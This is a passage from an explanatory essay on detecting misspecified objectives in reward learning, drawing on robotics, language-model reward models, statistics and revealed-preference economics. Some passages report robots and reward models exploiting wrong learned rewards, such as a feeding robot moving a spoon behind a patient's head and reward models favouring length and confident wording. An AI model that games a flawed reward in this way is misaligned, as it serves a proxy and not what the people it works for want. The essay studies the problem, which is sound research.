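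This result depends on a ban on negative weights, which Bobu and colleagues also imposed in their demonstration experiments to suit their features and planning program. Without the ban, the robot could give the laptop a weight of 2 and efficiency a weight of −1 (before scaling to length 1), which would mean that she likes wasting effort. B and D would then tie for best, and β̂ would again grow without limit. All four paths in this example are corners of the hull, so with negative weights allowed, no single demonstration could trigger a misspecification warning. Excluding implausible weightings makes the hypothesis space less expressive and preserves some of the robot's ability to detect misspecification.

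Something similar happened on the real arm. In one set of demonstrations that Bobu and colleagues collected, participants tried to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some also stayed well away from the laptop, and the one example shown from this group gave high confidence in the objective that put all its weight on the laptop. Others took the shortest path around themselves and ignored the laptop, and the example shown from that group gave low confidence in every objective. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the laptop objective kept some extra probability, but at lower confidence than in the separate set where participants were trying to avoid the laptop.

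The failure can occur even in a small hypothesis space, such as this robot's 19 candidates and three features, if one feature happens to vary with the missing one. A model with hundreds of features is more likely to contain such a feature, and can also combine several features that wouldn't be enough individually.

Bobu and colleagues point out that in these cases the robot may still do what the person wants, but using the wrong feature. In the four-path example, a robot that learns to protect the laptop will choose B, which suits her. This works only until somebody puts the laptop away or moves it to the other side of the table.

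### Networks that fit random labels

Many current systems compute the reward with a neural network instead of hand-picked features. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes to match examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that such networks can fit labels unrelated to the images. They trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with randomly replaced labels, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck".

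One network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100 per cent training accuracy on a standard ten-category collection of pictures with random labels. On new pictures it scored 9.78 per cent, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, it also reached 100 per cent in training, but scored about 86 per cent on new pictures. In a larger collection, a network learned 95 per cent of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. Training on random labels used the same procedure as training on true ones and took only a little longer. Networks could even fit pictures made entirely of random pixels.

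Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of measurements per example. This resembles the result about n − 1 features. Large networks usually have more parameters than that, so we can't tell from their fit to the training data whether the data contained a pattern.

Testing a learned reward on choices that the developers kept out of training can fail to reveal a missing objective. Accuracy on new pictures revealed the random labels because random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples. Choices driven by a missing objective do follow a pattern. If the person's real reason usually goes together with something the network can measure, the wrong explanation will predict her new choices too, as long as they come from the same kind of situation.

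### High accuracy and failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with three simulated robots, which had to reach a target with an arm, feed a patient with a spoon, and scratch an itch on a patient's arm, respectively. The researchers wrote down a true reward for each task and used it to label the better motion in each of 52,326 pairs. They trained a neural network to predict those labels, then trained a robot to maximize the reward the network had learned. For comparison, they trained another robot directly on the true reward.

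| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse robot above the better one. In reaching, for example, the robot that failed earned about 45 points and the one that succeeded earned about 3. So the robots failed because they had learned to earn a wrong reward, not because they lacked training.

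The feeding task shows how a wrong reward can predict well. In most of the recorded motions, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving farther backwards also brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward moving backwards, which correctly ranked nearly all the comparisons, including new ones. The robot then got an even higher reward by carrying the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind his head.

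Networks that predicted a person's comparisons more accurately did not always produce better robots. When Tien and colleagues simulated a person who chose by the Boltzmann model with β = 1, accuracy on new comparisons was at least as high as with an error-free person, but the resulting robots did far worse. Some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse robots than networks that were trained on less data and reached 98.5 per cent. Features irrelevant to the true reward also hurt performance. In the reaching task, performance rose almost in proportion to how many of these features the researchers removed.

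These experiments used synthetic choices and fairly small networks, and they measured predictive accuracy instead of β. With two options, though, high accuracy and a high β both mean that the person nearly always picks the option the model scores higher, so a confidence estimate would have shown little sign of misspecification.

### Reward models that are right for the wrong reasons

The same problem affects language models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train the language model. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting and confident wording among the superficial cues that reward models learn in place of quality. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes this to limited data, which can't separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes models that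 reward whatever predicts people's choices, whether or not it relates to quality. All three are summarising earlier experiments, which shows that researchers now treat the problem as established.

Wrong explanations are easy to find in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for simple properties that predict which response people preferred in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest predictors were features like length and formatting rather than particular words. In another part, none of the 95 properties tested was a significant predictor. A reward model could therefore score well on some kinds of question by measuring length, but not on all of them.

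Some reward models appear to use such shortcuts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined one model's scores for 50 pairs of responses and identified six potential shortcuts, such as favoring redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on examples built around these shortcuts made the study's reward models more robust to them, which is some evidence that the shortcuts were real.

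In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two responses, and measured how many of the human experts' reasons each model also gave. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50 per cent lower.

In one of their examples, a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, each at most 100 characters. The experts preferred the second response, mainly because the first left out the product's name and broke the length limit. Both o3 and o3-mini also chose the second. o3 checked the lengths and identified the missing name. o3-mini cited the second response's emoji and a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters" as strengths, and identified none of the experts' four reasons.

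Wang and colleagues then trained models to judge responses, rewarding one version for choosing what people chose and the other for also giving matching reasons. Both versions became about equally good at choosing during training. But training on choices alone reduced the share of human reasons that the model found from 25 to 21 per cent, while training on both raised it to 37 per cent. Training on choices alone also increased the share of the model's stated reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other, from 18 to 62 per cent. A developer who checked only how often the models matched people's choices would have missed the difference. It appeared on two harder tests, where the versions also trained on reasons scored about 4 to 6 percentage points higher on average.

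A model's written reasons may not have produced its choice, and the paper cites work suggesting that they often justify a decision after the fact. The comparison is therefore better evidence about what a good fit to choices fails to determine than about how these models decide. Still, it shows in a current system that two judges can fit the same choices almost equally well while differing in what they can explain and how they perform elsewhere.

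### When the larger space contains the truth

Designers still have reason to use large hypothesis spaces, because a robot can't learn an objective that it can't represent, and a larger space is more likely to contain the right one. Bobu and colleagues say it is desirable to keep enriching the robot's model, and suggest that a robot could switch to a more expressive space when β is very low for every candidate. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, irrelevant extra features did less harm than missing ones.

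A model that can fit anything can still fit well in practice. The networks that memorised random labels also learned to recognise real pictures. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this contrast as the puzzle to be explained, since the number of parameters was the same in both cases. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the experiments show that a network's design is not enough to predict how well it will generalise. The data and the training procedure matter too, and they can lead a very flexible network to a good explanation among the many that fit.

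In the four-path example, suppose the designer enlarges the hypothesis space by adding a feature for distance from the person's body, with a value of 2 for B and D and 0 for A and C. After B alone, the laptop objective fits better than the true one. It can give B a probability close to 1, while the true objective can't give it more than one half, because D would have served the person equally well. After B and D, the true objective can give the pair of choices a probability approaching 25 per cent (one half times one half), while the laptop objective can give at most 14 per cent. The evidence now favours the true objective, which was impossible while that objective was missing from the space.

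If a wrong objective and the true one are both among the candidates and fit about equally well, the problem is only underdetermination, and more evidence may settle it. But if the true objective isn't among the candidates, even a perfect search of them will end in a wrong answer, however well it fits.

In the three main tasks tested by Tien and colleagues, the reward network received all the information it needed to work out the true reward, so its errors came from underdetermination or from a failure to find the right combination of measurements. A separate test used the feeding task. When the learned reward could take the food into account, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When the food was hidden from the reward network, success fell to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot that also couldn't see the food but was trained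 on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the failure came from what the reward network could represent rather than what the robot could see.

Most of the evidence from language models seems closer to underdetermination. In the advertising example, o3-mini could have counted the length of each advertisement from the text. A good candidate may well have been available in such cases, so they are not direct failures of the confidence method. They support the objection in a more limited way, by showing that expressive models contain wrong explanations that fit very well. The objection also depends on this being true when the right explanation is missing.

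Dragan, who co-authored both the confidence-method paper and the robot-feeding study, recommends in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024) that systems stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on one estimate. A system that had seen people respond well to a few emoji would then not conclude that they want as many as possible. Dragan adds that uncertainty won't help if people's feedback is systematically biased. The hypothesis space also limits this approach, because a robot can remain unsure between the laptop and the person's body only if it has a feature for each.

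Whether a larger space is better overall depends on how many errors it prevents and how many it hides. The earlier calculation assumed 1,000 interactions, and the person wanted something outside the hypothesis space in 100 of them. Suppose a richer model reduces the 100 to 40, but wrong candidates now fit so well that only 4 of the 40 look suspicious. Clumsy behaviour also becomes easier to explain, so false alarms fall from 45 to 19.

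| Invented example, out of 1,000 interactions | Small space | Large space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True objective missing, bad fit | 80 | 4 |
| True objective missing, good fit | 20 | 36 |
| True objective present, bad fit | 45 | 19 |
| True objective present, good fit | 855 | 941 |

With the larger space, the robot can learn what the person wants in 60 more interactions. But the number of wrong objectives that pass without a warning rises from 20 to 36, and only 17 per cent of flags indicate misspecification, down from 64. The larger space is probably worth it if an unnoticed error only puts a cup in the wrong place, but the smaller one may be safer if it could injure someone. Other numbers would give a different balance, and Bobu and colleagues did not measure how quickly their method gets worse at detecting misspecification as the space grows.

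## The reply that more diverse inputs expose the error

Bobu and colleagues answer their own objection in the same passage. A wrong hypothesis may explain any single input, but they expect that "eventually no hypothesis can explain all input". They think only a lot more human input can solve the problem, and they ask for research on how a robot could query people for diverse inputs.

The reply relies on the difference between explaining each input separately and explaining all of them with the same θ. In an expressive hypothesis space, any given input nearly always has some θ that explains it, but each additional input makes it harder for a single θ to explain them all.

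Suppose a robot scores paths by their efficiency and distance from a laptop, with weights θ₁ and θ₂ that can each be positive or negative. A person first takes the more efficient of two paths that are equally far from the laptop, so θ₁ > 0. Then she takes the farther of two equally efficient paths, so θ₂ > 0. Finally, she takes a path that is one unit less efficient and one unit closer to the laptop, because the alternative would pass too near her body. That requires θ₁ + θ₂ < 0. No weights explain all three choices, but any two can be explained together. For example, a robot that saw only the first and third could conclude that she likes cups near laptops.

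If no weighting of d features explains a set of comparisons, then some group of at most d + 1 of them is contradictory. With two features, three comparisons can be enough to reveal the contradiction, but with ten features it may take eleven, and any ten of those eleven would be consistent with some weighting.

### Counting the answers that a linear reward can explain

The number of inputs needed to rule out every candidate depends on the number of features. Suppose a person answers N comparisons, each between two behaviours. There are 2^N possible patterns of answers, and some of them agree with a linear reward on every comparison. Thomas Cover worked out how many do in a 1965 paper on systems of linear inequalities in pattern recognition.

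When the reward has two features, each weighting θ can be treated as a point on a circle, because only its direction matters. For each comparison, the options tie at two opposite points on the circle, and crossing either point reverses the predicted answer. So N comparisons cut the circle into 2N arcs, and all the weightings within an arc predict the same answers. With 12 comparisons, a linear reward can explain 24 of the 4,096 possible answer patterns.

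With more features, the comparisons cut up a sphere instead of a circle. A new comparison splits a region in two only if some weighting in that region makes the new options tie. The weightings that produce a tie form a sphere with one dimension fewer, already cut up by the earlier comparisons. If M(N, d) is the number of explainable patterns, this gives

M(N + 1, d) = M(N, d) + M(N, d − 1).

Starting from M(1, d) = 2, because either answer to a single comparison has an explanation, the solution is

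M(N, d) = 2 · Σ C(N − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1. Dividing by 2^N gives the chance that some linear reward perfectly explains a set of random answers.

| Comparisons | 3 features | 10 features | 100 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 3.3% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 50% | 100% |
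| 40 | below 0.001% | 0.05% | 100% |
| 200 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 50% |

The share is always one half when there are twice as many comparisons as features, and it soon falls to almost nothing as more comparisons are added. Twelve answers are therefore a reasonable test of a robot with three features but almost no test of a robot with ten. Forty answers would test the second robot well, since only about one random pattern in 1,900 would pass. This supports the reply, at least for linear rewards. More expressive models need more inputs, but for any fixed number of features, some number of inputs is enough.

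The formula assumes that the comparisons are in general position, and it counts only perfect explanations. A robot that allows for human error will accept more patterns. For each explainable pattern of 12 answers, 12 others differ from it in one answer, so a robot with three features that allows one mistake could accept up to 13 × 134 = 1,742 patterns, or 43 per cent of all possible patterns. The true figure is lower, because this counts many patterns more than once. With ten features and 40 answers, the same allowance gives at most 2.2 per cent, so extra answers can offset some tolerance for error.

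The assumption that answers are random is a bigger problem, because people whose objective is missing from the robot's model don't answer at random. Suppose a person cares only about distance from her body, which the robot doesn't measure, and the path farther from her body is also farther from the laptop in 95 per cent of comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the laptop objective alone will fit all of 12 answers with probability 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, and all of 40 answers with probability 13 per cent. The chance that some weighting of the robot's objectives fits every answer is at least this high.

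After a few hundred comparisons, it's very unlikely that any hypothesis will still explain all her answers, but the robot doesn't need one that does. If her answers match the laptop objective 95 per cent of the time, and the two options always differ by 1 in laptop distance, the best-fitting β for that objective is ln 19, or about 2.9. Ten thousand more comparisons would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't lower it. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would raise a flag only if her answers matched the laptop objective less than about 62 per cent of the time. So the reply is right that no hypothesis will explain everything, but the robot will still treat one that explains nearly everything as the truth plus slight noise.

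### A thousand demonstrations in one kitchen

The four-path example from the previous section has the same problem. After the woman took path B and then path D to protect her body, the robot settled on the laptop objective with β̂ ≈ 1.10. If she alternates between B and D a thousand times, the average laptop distance of her choices stays at 1.5, so the estimate stays at 1.10.

A single extra demonstration in a different situation can expose an error that two thousand demonstrations in the original kitchen would leave hidden. Suppose she demonstrates B once, and then somebody moves the laptop across the table, so that paths A, B, C and D now score 2, 0, 1 and 0 for distance from it. The paths' efficiency is unchanged and B still avoids her body, so she takes B again. Under the laptop objective, her first choice had the best score and her second has the worst. The best fit for that objective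 satisfies exp(2β) = 2, which gives β̂ ≈ 0.35. Efficiency alone gives 0.42. The highest β̂ for any mixture of the two with no negative weights is about 0.43, so a robot with a threshold of 0.5 raises a flag.

Some situations can never expose the error. Write ψ(x) for the missing feature and v for the weight the person gives it, and suppose that in every situation the robot has seen, ψ is a linear function of the features it measures: ψ(x) = a·φ(x) + c. Her true reward is then

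θ·φ(x) + vψ(x) = (θ + va)·φ(x) + vc.

The constant vc adds the same amount to every option, so it cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. A robot that uses the weights θ + va and ignores ψ therefore predicts the same probabilities as the true reward for every choice she could make. More data will only make the robot more confident in those weights, provided its hypothesis space allows them. The constant can differ between situations. If every path in one kitchen passes 20 centimetres farther from her body than from the laptop, and every path in another kitchen passes 50 centimetres farther, the robot can still substitute one distance for the other in both kitchens.

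A more expressive model makes this harder to avoid. A neural network can make up for a missing feature if that feature is any function of the known ones that the network can represent, not only a linear one. More situations that look different to a designer will therefore fail to separate the right objective from a wrong one. So the reply needs the number of inputs given by Cover's formula, and those inputs must come from situations where the person's real reason and its substitutes would lead to different behaviour.

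People sometimes supply such inputs by accident, as they did in the set of demonstrations where Bobu and colleagues found that the laptop objective served as a proxy for distance from the body. In an earlier set, the researchers had asked for the same thing, with the same start and end points for the arm, and confidence had been low throughout. In the later set, the participants began from a different position, from which some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop.

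When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations, confidence in the laptop objective stayed low because some participants had ignored the laptop. They conclude that more demonstrations can lower confidence if enough of them are uncorrelated with the substitute feature. If all 12 people had also avoided the laptop, pooling would have strengthened the wrong answer. The researchers pooled only within each set, so they didn't test whether demonstrations from both positions together would have ruled out the laptop objective.

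Pooling demonstrations can also raise confidence when the hypothesis space is adequate. In another set, participants tried to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path drops straight to just above the tabletop and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration didn't clearly identify the objective. All 12 demonstrations together identified it clearly, with a reasonably high β. More inputs can therefore average out clumsiness when the robot has the right objective available and reveal conflicts when it doesn't.

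### What repeating the same situation adds

Repeats in one kitchen can't break the link between the laptop and the person's body, but they do let us measure the noise without assuming any objective, because noise changes from one repeat to the next. Statisticians use this in the classical lack-of-fit test, which compares the scatter around a fitted model with the scatter among repeated readings.

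Suppose the true relationship is y = x², and an experimenter who assumes it is linear takes two readings at each of x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. One reading in each pair is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low. The best-fitting line is y = 3x − 1. It gives −1, 2, 5 and 8, while the pairs of readings average 0, 1, 4 and 9. The squared gaps between the eight readings and the line add up to 8.08. Dividing by 6 (eight readings minus two fitted numbers) and taking the square root gives an apparent noise of 1.16.

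The pairs give a much smaller estimate of the noise. Each reading is 0.1 from the average of its pair, so the squared gaps add up to 0.08. Dividing by 4 (eight readings minus four averages) gives 0.02, and the square root is 0.14. Most of what looked like noise around the line is therefore a consistent error in the line.

The test turns this into a ratio. Of the 8.08, repeats account for 0.08 and the remaining 8 comes from the line missing the averages. Four averages minus two fitted numbers leaves 2 degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent ways the averages could depart from a line. The ratio is

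F = (8 / 2) / (0.08 / 4) = 4 / 0.02 = 200.

If the relationship were a straight line with normally distributed noise, a ratio this large would occur about once in 10,000 experiments. Even without repeats, the experimenter might notice that the averages lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a term for model error when a fitted model's residuals show a smooth or correlated pattern of this kind.

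The same comparison works for choices. Suppose the woman in the original kitchen repeats the task 100 times, taking B 50 times and D 50 times. The laptop objective at β̂ = 1.10 predicts about 64 Bs, 21 Ds and 7 each of A and C. If that model were right, she would avoid both A and C in only about two of every ten million sets of 100. The estimate of β is still too high to trigger a flag, but the repeats show that her departures from the laptop objective aren't random. They don't show what she cares about. The test can also reject an adequate model when people copy their previous choices, because copying makes them look less noisy than they are.

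Expressiveness weakens this test too. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it will pass exactly through any four averages the experimenter fits it to. This leaves no degrees of freedom for testing the fit. Similarly, a robot with three suitable features and freely signed weights can reproduce how often a person takes each of four paths, whatever her reasons.

Suppose the true relationship is y = 2^x instead, which no cubic matches everywhere. At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 the true values are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a cubic fits them perfectly, so even a million repeated readings at those points wouldn't reveal the error. But at x = 5 that cubic gives 26, while the true value is 32. Once there are enough repeats to estimate the cubic precisely, readings at this new point can expose the error. Repeats determine how large a gap has to be before noise can't explain it, but if the model is flexible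 enough to fit all the old situations, only new ones can produce a gap.

### More data from a machine with friction

Scientists have the same problem when they use measurements to estimate a physical quantity in a simplified model. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) studied it with a simple machine, in a paper called *Learning about physical parameters*. Someone puts an amount of effort x into the machine and it produces an amount of work y. The model says that y is proportional to x, and the aim is to find the constant of proportionality, which is the machine's efficiency without losses. Its true value is 0.65. But the real machine has friction and other losses, so it produces

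y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

At an effort of 4, the ideal machine would produce 2.6 units of work and the real one produces about 2.17. A proportional model has no term for the losses, so its estimate must drop below 0.65 to fit the readings.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives results for samples of different sizes over three ranges of effort. The number after each estimate is its standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty reported by the analysis.

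| Readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, adding readings hardly moves the estimate but shrinks its uncertainty, which increases confidence in a wrong value. The true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 readings and more than 6 away with 91. *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps* (2025) uses the same machine and also finds that more measurements can't compensate for a wrong model. *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* (2018) attributes the overconfidence to the assumption that every gap between model and data is independent noise. A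 robot makes the same assumption when it treats the effects of a missing objective as clumsiness.

The error is also hard to see, because the best straight line stays within 0.1 of the machine's true output for efforts between 0.1 and 4. O'Hagan remarks that it takes a lot of data to notice any curvature.

The error is easier to detect by comparing the columns. The efficiency that best fits the wrong model depends on the range, because friction takes a larger share of the work at high effort. With 91 readings in each range, the estimates for low and high effort are 0.611 and 0.528. The difference is almost four times its standard deviation (assuming that the samples are independent), so a single efficiency is unlikely to have produced both. With 11 readings in each range, the estimates differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation. Exposing the error therefore required readings from both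 ranges, and enough of them in each.

*When precision exceeds fidelity* (Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in estimates of a black hole's mass. The researchers fitted several models to radio observations of gas orbiting the centre of a galaxy, all with the same simplified description of how brightly the gas shines. Three of the models also estimated how much of the central mass was stars. When the observation was blurry, changes in that estimate partly compensated for the error in the description of the gas. This improved the fit but, by the researchers' estimate, inflated the inferred mass of the black hole by between 22 and 66 per cent.

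More equally blurry readings would not have helped, since each observation already supplied at least 100,000 data points. A second observation, about eight times sharper, made it possible to separate the black hole's pull from that of the stars, and the estimated error in these models became too small to distinguish from zero. Two other models used a distribution of stars taken from images, which left them less freedom to compensate, and they showed no detectable error of this kind even with the blurry data.

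A scientist who suspects that a model is wrong can also add a correction, an unknown smooth function for whatever the model leaves out. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tried this with their machine. The claimed uncertainty became much wider and stopped shrinking around the wrong value, but the estimate still missed the true value of 0.65. O'Hagan explains that for any efficiency, some correction makes the model match reality perfectly, so even unlimited readings can't determine how much of the output comes from the model and how much from the correction. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, propose a different kind of correction but meet the same limit, because their method needs the correction's average size to be fixed in advance.

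Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after building in some knowledge of friction: the correction is zero at zero effort and becomes increasingly negative as effort rises. Without that knowledge in the correction, more readings at efforts up to 4 improved the machine's predicted output at an effort of 1.5 but not at an effort of 6.

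## Judging fit against what the hypothesis space could have fitted

A good fit is evidence for a hypothesis space only if the space could have fitted badly. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's unrestricted correction fails this condition because it can make any efficiency match the readings. A reward with enough features to fit every choice fails it too. An estimate of β̂ = 3 therefore means little until we know what β̂ would have been for someone who chose at random or wanted something else.

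Economists have the same problem when they ask whether people's purchases are consistent with any stable preference. The set of possible stable preferences is a very large hypothesis space, and many shoppers pass the test easily.

### Shoppers who contradict themselves

Suppose a woman spends $6 on apples and bread in each of two weeks. In the first week an apple costs $2 and a loaf costs $1, and she buys three apples. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys three loaves. She could have bought three loaves for only $3 in the first week, so she apparently preferred the apples. But in the second week she could have bought three apples for $3, and she chose the loaves. If she always likes more food, no stable preference explains both purchases.

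Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a set of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, some utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward) explains all of them. Hal Varian turned this into a condition that is easier to check, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh explain in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (2013). A bundle the shopper bought is revealed preferred to every other bundle she could have afforded at the time, and these comparisons can form chains. If a chain ranks A at least as high as B, the axiom requires that she never bought B when A would have cost less.

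Even one tiny contradiction fails the test, so economists also use a graded measure, Afriat's efficiency index. It is roughly the share of her budget that a shopper doesn't waste through inconsistent choices. The woman who switched from apples to loaves scores 0.5, because each week she could have bought the other bundle for half the money. If she had bought 2.1 apples and 1.8 loaves in the first week, then 1.8 apples and 2.1 loaves in the second, the other bundle would have cost $5.70 each time, and her index would be 0.95. Like β, the index measures how closely behaviour follows some objective.

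*How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) points out that passing a revealed preference test can be a success for the theory or a sign that almost any behaviour would pass. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) proposed distinguishing the two by calculating how often imaginary shoppers who spend their whole budget at random would fail the test. This failure rate is the test's power.

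In the two-week example, a random shopper contradicts herself only if she buys more than two apples in the first week and more than two loaves in the second. Each of these purchases has a probability of one third, so the power is one ninth, and 89 per cent of random shoppers pass. If prices had stayed the same and her income had doubled, the power would be zero, because nothing she could buy in the second week would contradict what she bought in the first. Andreoni and colleagues cite a warning by Blundell, Browning and Crawford that tests on annual household data may be weak for this reason, since incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

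Random shoppers are convenient for comparison but unrealistic, so Andreoni and colleagues also build artificial shoppers from real people's purchases. This can change which experiment looks more demanding. If people tend to choose bundles near the point where two budgets cross, a small change in what they buy can produce a contradiction, so an experiment may test them well even if few of them fail.

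In most tests, a shopper counts as rational unless her choices contradict each other. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by assuming that she behaves randomly and testing whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. When the budgets are few or undemanding, the data usually aren't strong enough to reject it.

### Subtracting what the theory allows

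Reinhard Selten's score, published in 1991, combines fit and flexibility in one number:

score = pass rate − share of possible outcomes that the theory allows.

A theory that allows everything always passes but scores 1 − 1 = 0, while one that passes despite allowing almost nothing scores close to 1.

The previous section counted the answer patterns that a linear reward can explain. With twelve comparisons there are 4,096 possible patterns, of which a robot with three features can explain 134 and a robot with ten can explain 4,072. Suppose both robots explain a person's answers perfectly. The scores are

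1 − 134/4,096 ≈ 0.97 for three features, and
1 − 4,072/4,096 ≈ 0.006 for ten.

A designer can do the same for the β warning before deploying the robot. In the kitchen with four paths and a threshold of 0.5, a robot that measures only efficiency would accept a single demonstration of path A and flag the other three. A second robot that also measures distance from the laptop, but allows no negative weights, would accept A and B. A third that measures both and allows negative weights would accept all four. When the person demonstrates B, the second robot's fit scores 0.5 and the third's scores 0, although both report high confidence.

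The score can favor a hypothesis space that fails some users, which is a problem for anyone who has to serve every user. Suppose the three-feature robot explains the answers of 70 people in 100 and the ten-feature robot explains all 100. The smaller space still scores higher, 0.67 to 0.006, even though it can't represent what the other 30 people want.

A high score also doesn't rule out that a person's objective is missing from the hypothesis space. The share of allowed outcomes measures how often random answers would pass, but people whose objective is missing still answer systematically. In the earlier example, where distance from the laptop usually stood in for distance from the woman's body, the laptop objective has a better than even chance of matching all twelve of her answers. Whenever it does, the three-feature robot scores 0.97 with the wrong objective.

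### Fitting invented data

Selten's score counts only exact fits, which makes it unsuitable for many models with continuous outcomes. Einsiedler (2026) explains in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that a formula with a few adjustable numbers typically matches almost none of the possible data exactly, so it scores as extremely strict. The same formula may still come close to nearly all possible data.

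In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) instead measure how closely a model can fit data. They generate many synthetic data sets, fit the model to each, and divide its error by the error of a naive model. The average of this ratio is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model fits every data set perfectly and 1 if the model never improves on the naive one.

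They applied this to prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles. Their version has one adjustable number for a person's attitude to money and two for how she distorts probabilities. The data contained 8,906 answers to questions about 25 gambles, each answer giving the sure amount that a person considered as good as the gamble. The naive model valued each gamble at its average payout and had a mean squared error of 98.32. Prospect theory reduced this to 63.75, and a model free to predict any amount for each gamble reached 61.87. Prospect theory therefore achieved

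(98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87) = 95 per cent

of the possible improvement, a measure the paper calls completeness.

The researchers then generated 100 sets of valuations at random, requiring only that every value lay between the two prizes and that a better gamble never had a lower value than a worse one. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was only 0.29, meaning that on average it removed 71 per cent of the naive model's error on these invented valuations. Flexibility therefore explains some, but not all, of its success with real people.

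| Numbers left adjustable | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Attitude to money and one for probability | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Both for probability | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Attitude to money only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The two middle versions have the same number of adjustable parameters, but one is both more restrictive and more accurate. Counting features is therefore only a rough guide to expressiveness. A robot's designer could instead invent demonstrations, record the highest β̂ the robot finds for each, and count how many exceed the β̂ from a real person's demonstration. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a similar comparison as one way of combining their two measures.

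A model's measured restrictiveness depends on which invented data the designer considers plausible. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the distribution they drew the data from, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, and they judged it flexible across that range. It was more restrictive, at 0.50, on gambles with three possible prizes.

These calculations search for the best-fitting parameters and treat every setting as equally acceptable. Einsiedler argues that a theory also includes the settings its users consider plausible. She drew parameters for prospect theory from values in earlier research instead of fitting them to the new data, and the predictions kept 66 per cent of the fitted version's completeness. The formula alone excluded little behaviour, but the distribution of earlier values excluded most of what it allowed. A robot with many features could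 also make fairly definite predictions if it had learned from other owners which weightings are common.

### The marginal likelihood

Bayesian statistics has its own way to penalise flexibility. The marginal likelihood of a hypothesis space is the probability it gave to the data before seeing them:

P(data | Θ) = Σ_θ P(data | θ) P(θ).

The marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the whole hypothesis space, is the denominator of Bayes' rule. Its value is hard to interpret on its own, but comparing the values for two spaces on the same data avoids that difficulty.

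Probabilities add up to 1, so a space that can explain more patterns assigns less probability to each. Einsiedler credits the standard account of this automatic penalty, the Occam factor, to work in 1992 by David MacKay and by Jefferys and Berger. If each robot spreads its probability evenly over the patterns it can explain, the three-feature robot gives the person's twelve answers a probability of 1/134, and the ten-feature robot gives them 1/4,072. The data therefore favour the smaller space by about 30 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would now give the smaller space a probability of 97 per cent.

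The result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the ten features include the original three, and the designer expects the other seven to matter only occasionally. She gives half the larger space's probability to the 134 patterns that the first three features can explain. Without any change to either robot's list of objectives, the larger space's marginal likelihood for these answers rises to 1/268, and the smaller space's advantage falls from 30:1 to 2:1.

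The prior on a continuous weight can change the marginal likelihood even when it hardly affects the final estimate. If a designer widens the range of a uniform prior tenfold, and the data pin the weight down well inside the old range, the marginal likelihood falls tenfold while the posterior stays almost the same.
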